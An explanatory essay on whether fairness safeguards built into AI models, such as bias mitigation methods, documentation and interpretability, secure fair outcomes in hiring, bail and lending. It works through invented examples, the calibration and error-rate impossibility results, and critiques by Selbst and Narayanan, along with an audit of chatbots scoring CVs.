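# Whether fairness safeguards built into AI models secure fair outcomes in use

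## What model safeguards and fairness outcomes are

Organisations use AI models to help decide whom to interview for a job, which patients need extra care, and which families a social worker should visit. The models learn from records of earlier cases, so they can carry old inequalities into new decisions. Model-level safeguards are measures that a developer takes while building a model to make it fairer or easier to check. Developers measure how differently a model treats groups of people and try to reduce the difference. They also publish documents about the model and try to make its workings easier to inspect.

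A model affects the people it sorts only through the decisions that a company or public body makes after buying the system, configuring it and handing it to its staff. The fairness outcome is how the benefits, burdens and errors from those decisions fall on different groups.

### One application, from training data to job offer

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to an insurance company for a job handling claims, and the company screens applications with software. A developer has trained the software's model on the CVs of several thousand earlier employees, each labelled with whether a manager later rated the person's work as good. In the notation of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), X stands for the facts about a person, Y for the outcome of interest, and the model is a function that predicts Y from X. Nobody knows the applicant's Y yet, and the model's prediction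 of it will be imperfect. Baumann gives several reasons: the data may contain measurement errors, omit something important, or encode the biases of past decisions.

To make a model usable for screening, a software firm builds it into a product, turns its prediction into a score from 0 to 100, writes a manual and sells the result to employers. This firm is a developer, which here means any organisation that builds the model or the product. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, makes much the same distinction in its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but uses "provider" instead of "developer". It also uses "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates a model into a system, whether the model is its own or somebody else's.

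The insurer's personnel department then chooses which vacancies to use the tool for and the score above which the software recommends an interview. It may also change what the tool is for. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2023 survey, points out that software for matching CVs to job descriptions mainly helps employers find candidates but may also serve to screen them.

Suppose the applicant scores 74 and the cut-off is 70. A recruiter who sees the recommendation and reads her CV can still pass her over. If he does not, a manager interviews her, compares her with four others and makes one offer. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides this process into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, and *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) adds evaluation after hiring. The 2025 paper also warns that designers of fair hiring algorithms often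 overlook how effects cascade from one stage to the next.

Safeguards mostly act early on this route, in the data, the model and the product. An observer can measure the result for different groups at any later point, such as who got a recommendation, an interview or the job. Later measurements include more choices by other people. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires an early measurement, a yearly bias audit, even for software that only screens CVs. In the example accompanying *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, the vendor gives the auditor pooled data from several employers. Such figures describe the tool's record across its customers, and the insurer's own applicants and cut-off could produce quite different ones.

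### What each kind of safeguard promises

Bias mitigation means changing the data, the training or the outputs to make the difference between groups, on a chosen measure, smaller than it would otherwise be. Baumann sorts the methods by whether they intervene before training, during it, or afterwards in the rule that turns predictions into decisions. Methods of the last type often set different cut-offs for different groups, at a step the insurer also controls.

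Transparency, in the sense of documentation, means telling outsiders what data went into the model, what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. Documentation, such as the manual that comes with the screening software, is meant to let a buyer, auditor or regulator judge whether the tool suits a particular use. It doesn't change the model, so it can make outcomes fairer only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

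Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to a result. For example, a recruiter might learn that a two-year break in employment lowered an applicant's score. This matters if such breaks are more common among women. Interpretability is meant to let people catch a bad reason before it leads to a rejection, or contest it afterwards. This too depends on someone who checks the reasons, understands them and has the authority to act.

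### The basic measures

The numbers below are invented. A tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and either recommends an interview or does not. The table also shows how every applicant would have performed, which no employer could know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would do the job well | 50 | 35 |
| Recommended, would do well | 40 | 20 |
| Recommended, would not do well | 10 | 5 |
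| Not recommended, would do well | 10 | 15 |
| Not recommended, would not do well | 40 | 60 |

**Selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable result:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number of applicants

The selection rate is 50% for group A and 25% for group B. "Selected" need not mean hired. New York's definition covers people "selected to move forward in the hiring process" (quoted in Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*).

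**Impact ratio** compares that rate with the best-placed group's:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Group B's ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 is generally regarded as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically significant (too large to put down to chance) and significant in practice. A stricter usage limits the term "adverse impact" to ratios that are both below 0.8 and statistically significant. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

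Statistical significance matters most when groups are small. Finer categories can expose a gap that broad ones hide, but the groups may then be too small to show whether the gap is real. In New York's worked example, the tool selects 48% of 1,390 men and 47% of 1,181 women, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84. When the auditor splits the applicants by both sex and race, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789. But the tool selected seven of only 17 such women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the auditor justifies it, and these women make up less than 1%.

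**Error-rate parity** asks whether the tool makes mistakes equally often for each group. There are two rates to compare:

false positive rate = unsuitable people recommended ÷ all unsuitable people

false negative rate = suitable people not recommended ÷ all suitable people

Parity requires the false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, and here neither is. The false positive rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 20% in group A and 5 ÷ 65 = 8% in group B. The false negative rate is 10 ÷ 50 = 20% in group A and 15 ÷ 35 = 43% in group B, so a capable applicant from group B is more than twice as likely to be overlooked as one from group A.

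**Calibration** asks whether a score means the same thing whoever receives it. Using S for the score, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as follows, for every value s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

This criterion requires that, among people with the same score, the same proportion turn out well in both groups. The invented tool has just two scores, "recommend" and "do not recommend", and it meets the criterion because in each group 80% of the people it recommends would do well, as would 20% of the rest. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the score must also match the actual proportion, so that 80% of people who score 0.8 turn out well.

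These measures require quite different records from an employer. Selection rates and impact ratios need only a count of who applied and who went forward. Error rates and calibration need Y, which the insurer sees only for people it hires. Even then, it sees a manager's rating. If managers underrate one group, a score can be perfectly calibrated to the ratings and still repeat the managers' bias.

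### Why calibration and equal error rates collide

The table's tool is calibrated and has unequal error rates, and no cleverer design would fully cure this as long as prediction is imperfect and the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is the share of a group that truly has the quality in question, here 50% and 35%. Try to repair the tool for group B. To match group A's false negative rate of 20%, it must recommend 28 of the 35 suitable people. If a recommendation is to go on meaning an 80% chance of success, it can then include only 7 unsuitable people, which makes a false positive rate of 7 ÷ 65, or 11%, still well short of group A's 20%. Raising that rate to 20% as well means recommending 13 unsuitable people, and now only 28 of 41 recommendations, or 68%, are good ones. The same recommendation has come to mean different things in the two groups. Chouldechova puts the constraint in one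 equation, where p is the base rate, PPV the share of recommended people who turn out well, and FPR and FNR the two error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV is the same for both groups and p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a more general result for scores with many values. They replace error rates with two conditions on average scores. People who truly have the quality must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. Both conditions can hold alongside calibration only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to human judges and recruiters as well as software.

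Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both claims correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates in the equation, if PPV and the false negative rate are equal across groups, the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The conflict shrinks as the gap in base rates narrows, so a tool can come close to equalising all three measures when the groups' base rates are similar.

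Where they differ a lot, someone has to choose a standard of fairness. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a widely used software package for measuring such gaps, treats the conflict as a disagreement over what fairness is, which mathematics cannot settle. Some professional bodies have chosen a standard. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, the American Psychological Association, in its principles for personnel tests, asks testers to look for scores that systematically over- or under-predict performance for a group, and explicitly rejects the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. The four-fifths rule instead compares outcomes between groups. A developer who promises a "fair" hiring model has usually picked one of these standards, and the buyer may have another in mind.

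### Fair scores, recommendations, decisions and consequences

An agreed fairness standard can apply to a model's score or to the recommendation based on it. Calibration is the usual test of whether the score is fair, but the fairness of the recommendation also depends on the cut-off. Chouldechova notes that even when a score is well calibrated, the "high risk" label can be more accurate for one group than the other at a given cut-off, because the two groups' scores above it may be distributed differently. An employer can therefore choose a cut-off that produces unfair recommendations from a developer's fair score.

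A fair decision depends on what people do with the recommendation. Suppose the insurer's recruiters interview all 50 recommended applicants from group A but only 15 of the 25 from group B. The impact ratio drops from 0.5 at the recommendation to 0.3 at the interview, even though the model has not changed. Recruiters could instead narrow the gap by reading further down the list. Kleinberg and colleagues describe risk scores as an input to a larger framework that makes the decision. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) is subtitled "Why Fairness Requires More Than a Fair Prediction Model".

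Whether a consequence is fair depends on how the decision affects people's lives. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk rating brings the maximum penalty and any other rating the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups is the gap between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the difference in how often each group is rated high risk. If a high-risk rating adds ten months and the false positive rates are 20 percentage points apart, people who would not have reoffended serve two months longer on average in one group than in the other. Some agencies instead use risk scores to direct help to people at high risk, in which case the same gap in error rates gives one group more support. Most group measures don't distinguish between these punitive and supportive uses because, as Baumann observes, they compare decisions or error rates and not the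 consequences. Fairlearn's guide instead defines unfairness by its harms to people, such as withheld opportunities or a service that works worse for some than for others.

There are three main views on how far safeguards built into a model secure fair outcomes for applicants. The first is that they contribute a great deal, because a model's bias affects every decision made with it and the developer is best placed to remove that bias. The second is that fairness depends on the whole decision process, so no property of a model can secure it unless the cut-offs, staff and institution are also considered. The third is that developers are responsible for what they build and disclose, and deployers for how they configure the system, use it and monitor its results.

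## The case for building fairness into the model

Supporters of this view often begin by pointing out that bias in people is hard to find and cure. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had answered real job advertisements with fictitious CVs, half of them under distinctively Black names. The CVs with white names received 50% more calls to interview. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares this experiment with a later study that found racial bias in an algorithm for allocating health care. The CV experiment took months of near-covert work, with faxed applications and dedicated voicemail numbers. The researchers who tested the algorithm could in effect check what it would do with one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times.

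The repairs differed even more. The experiment showed that employers discriminated on average, but not which ones did, and Mullainathan thinks that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best. The researchers and the manufacturer had each already built a prototype of a corrected algorithm.

### Testing a model and tracing its bias

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, turn this contrast into a legal argument. They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but an investigator can experiment with it. In a counterfactual test, for example, the investigator runs the same case twice, changing only a group marker, and compares the results. A hiring manager asked whether that change would have affected her decision may not know, even if she is honest.

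Kleinberg and colleagues also separate the program that scores applicants, the "screener", from the "trainer" that produces it from past data. People choose the outcome the trainer should predict, the facts it may use and the way it learns, including which past cases it learns from. Those choices determine the screener, so any discrimination in it must come from them, and each choice can leave a record. If a firm claims that its model predicts punctuality because the firm values punctuality most, a lawyer can check the claim against years of performance reviews. They conclude that algorithms call for legal "safeguards against the biases of the people who built them" rather than against algorithms as such.

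A biased model may also reveal bias in the people whose decisions it learned from. If a firm trains a model on its managers' past hires and the model prefers men, the managers probably did too. Kleinberg and colleagues think retraining the model on a more objective outcome, such as productivity, would help more than going back to the managers' judgement. Mullainathan, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, argues that each unfair algorithm should make us worry even more about human decisions. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a psychology review, finds some promise in algorithmic decisions but cautions that flawed inputs will reproduce existing disparities or make them worse.

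The legal argument depends on access to companies' models and training data. Kleinberg and colleagues want rules that make companies store both and open them to examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Bias in human decisions can also be measured to some extent. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure unjustified disparities in both kinds of decision, such as a tendency to hire members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. This weakens the claim that bias is easier to detect in models than in people. It does less to weaken the claim that bias is easier to repair in models, since an employer that measures bias in a thousand managers must still change how each of them decides.

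Giving a model more information can sometimes make it fairer. Suppose managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. A model without data on gender has to interpret the ratings the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women. If gender is included, the model will learn from sales records that the ratings predict nothing for women, and will ignore them. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea in simulated college admissions, using survey data on about 4,700 American students. With the share of admitted students who went on to get low grades held at 14%, a race-blind model admitted a class that was 7% Black. Equalising the two groups' average school records beforehand raised this to 11%, and letting the model use race raised it to 19%.

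In their simulation with New York bail records, releasing defendants by predicted risk would have cut the jail population by 42% with no rise in missed court dates, and Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most. Both simulations assume that the institution does exactly what the model recommends. The admissions model also faces a legal obstacle, because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

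### One repair for many deployers

Bias in a model affects every organisation that uses it, and so does a repair to the model. Mullainathan estimates that the health-care algorithm, which used past spending as a stand-in for illness, had affected about 100 million people in the United States. A software update could reach every hospital that uses such a product, while an anti-bias course would have to succeed in each hospital separately.

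Building fairness into a model works best when all the customers share that model, and many don't. Of the 19 vendors of hiring assessments in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, eight offered assessments built on the client's own data. These vendors have no single model to correct, but they can build a correction into the procedure that produces each client's model. One of them, pymetrics, made custom models and cited the four-fifths rule as its standard.

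Most deployers could not make such repairs themselves. The insurer in the earlier example has a score and a manual, but no training data or code. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same problem in government, where agencies often lack the staff to build or maintain a model, so they buy one from a company that keeps its workings secret.

That dependence can also prevent repairs. Once an agency has installed a system, the vendor can charge high prices for updates, and agencies short of money often go without. The result is what Koepke and Robinson, two critics of risk assessment in bail decisions, call "zombie predictions", or forecasts based on conditions that no longer exist. So the capacity argument shows that the developer is usually the only party able to repair the model, but not that it will. Vendors' own claims give limited reassurance. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports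 that in April 2019, three of the 19 vendors referred to the four-fifths rule on their websites and nine mentioned bias only in general terms.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing, a method from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the insurer's developer has records of 100 employees, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. Managers rated 36 of the 60 as good and 12 of the 40, which is 60% and 30%. A model trained on these records will tend to treat membership of group B, or anything that goes with it, as a bad sign. The developer leaves all the ratings alone and gives each record a weight:

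weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common it would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. For employees in group A with a good rating, the weight is 0.60 × 0.48 ÷ 0.36 = 0.8.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, not good | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
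| Group B, good | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, not good | 28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

The weighted share of good ratings is now 28.8 ÷ 60 = 48% in group A and 19.2 ÷ 40 = 48% in group B. A good employee from group B counts twice as much as one from group A.

The method guarantees only this equality, and only in the weighted training data. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, the method is useful only if the model can take the weights into account. Even then, the model's recommendations may remain unequal. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 rounds of simulations in which a model predicted a fairly rare event, such as an illness. Where the event's true rate differed between the two groups, reweighing roughly halved the gap between their rates of positive predictions, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage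 points.

In one set-up, where the minority group had the higher true rate (13.5% against 10%), reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the minority's rate getting worse. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The minority's miss rate rose because reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the overall rate, which mostly reflects the larger group.

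The simulations used correct labels, and Ionescu and colleagues point out that the same shift may correct an error if the records undercount a group's true cases. For the insurer, that depends on whether group B's 30% reflects the employees' work or the managers' prejudice, but the weights are the same either way. The method also assumes that future applicants will resemble past employees, and it places no limit on where the insurer sets its cut-off.

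### A fairness constraint during training

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the fewest errors among models that keep a chosen gap between groups small. If the chosen measure is the selection rate, the problem is:

minimise the error rate, subject to |P(selected | group) − P(selected)| ≤ ε for every group

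Here ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. The method treats the problem as a game between two players, one proposing a model and the other penalizing gaps larger than ε. It turns these into penalties on individual training examples, so that selecting someone from an over-selected group is penalized more and selecting someone from an under-selected group less. An ordinary training algorithm fits a new model using these penalties, and the process repeats until neither player can gain much by changing. The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each new case. A developer who doesn't want this randomness can use a single model, possibly with lower accuracy or a slightly larger gap.

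Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the limit approximately holds for the whole population from which the training examples came. The margin of error depends on how many examples each group has. For most types of model, it is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so a group with a hundredth as many examples as another has a margin about ten times as wide. The proof does not cover other populations. If a developer trains a model on one employer's applicants and sells it to another employer, the second employer may face distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the model and the cases it is used on.

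### Different cut-offs for different groups

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, adjust the decision rule without changing the trained model. The developer needs a sample of people whose scores, groups and true outcomes are known. For each group, the developer works out what share of the suitable people would pass at every possible cut-off. The developer then finds the pairs of cut-offs, one for each group, that let the same share of suitable people pass in both groups, and picks the pair with the lowest loss from wrong decisions.

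If the invented tool in the first section gave a finer score, the developer could lower group B's cut-off until its capable applicants passed as often as group A's. Hardt and colleagues call this standard "equal opportunity". Their "equalized odds" standard also requires equal false positive rates. Meeting it usually requires some randomness, so that applicants who score between two cut-offs pass with a set probability.

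Hardt and colleagues illustrate the cost of fairness criteria with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender. A single cut-off for everyone earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal opportunity reduced that to 92.8%, equalized odds to 80.2% and equal selection rates to 69.8%. They see some merit in making the lender bear this cost because the lender, unlike the applicants, can invest in better prediction.

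The method equalises the chosen error rates in the population the sample was drawn from, provided the sample is large and its outcomes are reliable. In use, somebody must know each applicant's group, and the deployer must keep the cut-offs unchanged. Hardt and colleagues deny that passing their test is a "proof of fairness". They construct two cases with identical statistics, which no test using only scores, groups and outcomes can tell apart. In one, the score relies partly on race itself, while in the other it relies on something like wealth, which directly affects repayment and also differs by race.

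Researchers disagree about which type of method works best. On four public datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that their constraint generally matched or beat separate cut-offs for each group, while reweighing often left a substantial gap. But in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models, some with Agarwal's method, and found that setting group cut-offs on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried. They attribute earlier results to comparing methods that started from different models or allowed different gaps. Their finding covers equal error rates on tabular data, not text or images. It slightly weakens the case for building fairness into the model, because the best-performing method adjusts the cut-offs, which a deployer can change.

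### Language models

A language model that writes text often has no single score to adjust, so developers pursue the same aim in other ways. In preference training, human raters (or another model following written principles) compare pairs of answers and mark down those that stereotype people or treat them differently by group. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also write standing instructions that accompany every request, for example to disregard names and gender when assessing a CV. Some researchers edit the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

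None of these methods has a guarantee like that of Agarwal and colleagues. Preference training shifts the model's tendencies on requests like those the raters saw, and a recruiter's requests may be quite different. An instruction helps only as far as the model follows it, and deployers commonly add their own. But the argument from reach is strongest for language models, since thousands of products may run on one model.

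### Patching a metric or examining the pipeline

Even people who work on fairness methods criticize how developers use them. Black, Naidu and colleagues argue in a 2023 article on "pipeline-aware" fairness that developers often reduce mitigation to enforcing one rather arbitrary metric on a finished system. This may improve the metric while changing little in practice, and at worst it widens the gap between groups. Baumann likewise identifies fairness constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

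They look for the cause of a gap among all the choices that went into the system, from whether to build it at all, through how to define the problem and collect data, to how to test and deploy it. If the insurer's model recommends too few women, the developer might suspect the managers' ratings. It could retrain the model to predict something else, such as how many claims an employee settles correctly, and then test again. This is a good reply to the charge of metric-patching, and it fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that bias enters through identifiable human choices.

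Building fairness into a model is harder in practice. In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its lending model, after the civil rights organisation NAACP raised concerns. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They rejected the usual mitigation methods, apparently because using race to change a model carried legal risks, and instead tested one combination of inputs after another. They found a less discriminatory model, though it performed somewhat worse, but Upstart had updated its own model before they finished. Black and colleagues think that better tools for locating the source of bias might have sped up the search.

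They also ran an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course, all of whom had studied machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, the students still struggled to say where a harm came from and which remedy would suit it. If trained students find this difficult, an insurer's personnel department is very unlikely to manage it, which supports the argument about capacity. The exercise also suggests that many developers would struggle. And because the pipeline extends to deployment, a developer who examines all of it needs facts that only the deployer has, such as who applied and what the recruiters did with the scores.

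## The case that fairness belongs to the whole decision process

Supporters of the second view think a developer who lacks the deployer's facts cannot certify even the model as fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, not of the tools used within them. On this account, calling a model fair on its own is a category error.

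"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" traces the mistake of judging a model's fairness apart from its use to abstraction, a method computer scientists learn in their first course. Abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. It makes software reusable, but the paper argues that in work on fairness it leads researchers into five "traps". Most of the paper's examples come from American courts, where judges see risk scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial.

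### The five traps

**The framing trap** is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The developer of a tool that advises judges on pretrial release may guarantee that, at certain cut-offs, the racial gap in its recommendations will stay below some figure. But the judge decides whether to release defendants, set bail or detain them. Judges who follow the recommendations more often for one group than for the other can create a gap that the tool did not have, much as the insurer's recruiters widened one in the earlier example.

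**The portability trap** is the assumption that a solution designed for one social setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues call Agarwal and colleagues' fairness constraint, which works with almost any model, "a stand-out example of abstract and portable design". They compare such methods to French lighting equipment that failed in West Africa because its designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity. A fairness standard can also fail when it is moved to a new setting. In hiring, a false negative may shut out a capable candidate, while a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail, so equalising false negative rates may suit an employer but be the wrong priority for a judge. Data can also be misused outside their original setting. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and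 colleagues, criticises researchers who test new fairness methods on the COMPAS records without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

**The formalism trap** is treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. Legality often depends on reasons as well as results. For example, an employer may be allowed to fire a woman for some reasons, but not because of her race. Software that enforces the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold covers only the first step of a legal test. The employer can reply that its selection method is job-related and necessary to the business, and the applicant can then point to an equally effective, less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use.

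Formal proof can also make a system harder to challenge. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class discussion of a company that is sued by a rejected applicant and tells the judge it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair. The students thought such a proof gave the algorithm a "Teflon coating".

**The ripple effect trap** is a failure to see how a tool changes the people and institutions around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they see it as an intrusion by a private company. Sentencing has several purposes, including rehabilitation and retribution, and a score for dangerousness may lead judges to favour protecting the public because it is the only purpose with a score. Defendants may react too, by answering dishonestly. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire with questions such as how many of a person's friends had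 been arrested, and an honest answer could raise the score.

*Making a Murderer*, a philosophy paper about these tools, adds that a score can influence a person's sentence, which can influence whether they offend again. A harsh score may therefore help cause the reoffending it predicts. Anyone who later checks the scores against reoffending records could mistake this effect for accurate prediction.

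**The solutionism trap** is the assumption that the best answer involves technology. A city that wants fewer people in jail before trial could commission a fairer risk score, or it could make release the default for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, which requires no score. A developer who starts with the score may never compare the two options.

Selbst and colleagues offer these as conceptual arguments and don't measure how often each trap occurs. Some traps leave more room for technical work than others. A developer could study how judges respond to scores and adjust the tool, but such a study couldn't settle who should decide what fairness means or whether a city should use risk scores at all.

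### Narayanan's premises

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) uses the same idea to criticize the whole movement for fair algorithms. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the work as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He thinks the movement has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions, and he bases his explanation on four premises.

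One argument for judging the whole decision process is that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. According to research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, which Narayanan cites, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the assessment was more biased than the judges. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. A test of the scores alone could not have predicted the statewide gap. Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) make the related point that when systems base decisions on predictions about individuals, good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

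He also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed may be wrong whoever they are, and comparing groups cannot show whether it is.

Narayanan's second premise is that disparities are often symptoms of a deeper problem. In 2016 journalists found that white residents of the areas they studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects the choice reflected segregation, income differences and shopping patterns, and he asks how much of that history a retailer must put right. Researchers can write a fairness definition to match almost any answer, so he thinks the question belongs to democratic politics.

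He sees hiring software as another symptom. Ordinary interviews are also poor at identifying who will do a job well, and he suspects that many employers buy doubtful tools because they don't much care whether the tools work. He calls making the software fair "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself covers up a broken hiring process.

The third premise concerns procedure. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system led the prime minister and cabinet to resign in 2021. Explanations and appeals could help a wrongly accused family clear its name, whereas equalising the rate of false accusations between groups would not. But these protections require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason for automating. Narayanan says developers and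 deployers have therefore resisted them more than they have resisted correcting statistical gaps.

The fourth premise is that bias audits draw attention away from whether a tool works. Vendors of machine-learning hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. He admits it is hard to test whether the push for fairness delays deeper reform or merely fails to bring it about.

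### An unbiased tool and one that works

A tool can pass several fairness tests without using any information about the applicants. Suppose the insurer in the first section replaced its software with a coin toss. About half of each group would get a recommendation, so the impact ratio would be about 1. The false positive and false negative rates would be about 50% in both groups. Only a calibration test would show a difference, because 50% of the recommended applicants in group A would do the job well, compared with 35% in group B. The insurer would need performance records to run that test. An audit that compares only selection rates, as New York's does, would show no problem.

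Real products can be nearly as arbitrary. Narayanan cites German journalists who tested Retorio, which scores applicants from video. The same video scored much higher after the journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested bias and competence together in eight public AI platforms, using 13 versions of their models. Webster wrote three fictitious CVs, gave each a series of names associated with Black, Hispanic and white men and women, and asked the models to score them from 1 to 100 for a suitable or more senior job. The baseline was the same CV with no name. xAI's Grok 3 looked the most neutral. On two of the CVs, its average score for every group matched the baseline. On the third, all the groups scored up to five points lower.

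Webster then removed the names and had each model score every CV for all three jobs. For a job in human resources, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 83 to the human resources CV, 61 to a call-centre manager's CV and 24 to a finance manager's CV. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster measured discernment as the share of the variation in scores explained by whether the CV matched the job. It was 0.79 for GPT-4o, the highest of the 13 models, and zero for Grok 3.

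A further test used two service-industry CVs, neither showing experience relevant to a finance director job. One was plain and well written, while the other was full of absurdly used financial terms and even claimed experience of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 scored the plain CV 15 and the absurd one 92. GPT-4o gave both low scores and identified the absurd one as something like satire.

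Webster calls this pattern the "Illusion of Neutrality", meaning that a model looks fair because it barely evaluates anyone. This slightly overstates the case against Grok 3, which did reject the plain service-industry CV. It seems to have responded to business vocabulary, which all three original CVs probably contained. But an employer that checked only for bias would still have preferred Grok 3 to several models that evaluated the CVs better.

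The audit tested free consumer chatbots from mid-2025, using one prompt and three white-collar jobs. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the rankings are out of date. Specialised hiring products may also behave differently. The distinction between neutrality and competence does not depend on the rankings.

The results support part of Narayanan's fourth premise, since a bias test by itself can make a bad tool look good. They don't show that bias tests must take the place of competence tests. Webster ran both and recommends that employers require both. GPT-4o also did well on both, and its average scores for the six groups never differed by more than about two points on the same CV. A competence test is still a test of the model, and a developer can run it before selling the model.

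A useless screening tool may be unfair even if it treats all applicants alike. Narayanan thinks it demeans people by making them perform for a machine. He adds that employers mostly use such screening for low-paid work in shops and call centres, so the burden falls on poorer applicants. A fairness measure applied to one employer's system cannot detect this, because it compares only people who had to use the tool.

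### Studying algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", his term for public or private organisations that make decisions with a mixture of policies, software and staff. He looks at how such an organisation sets its goals, turns them into policy and decides individual cases.

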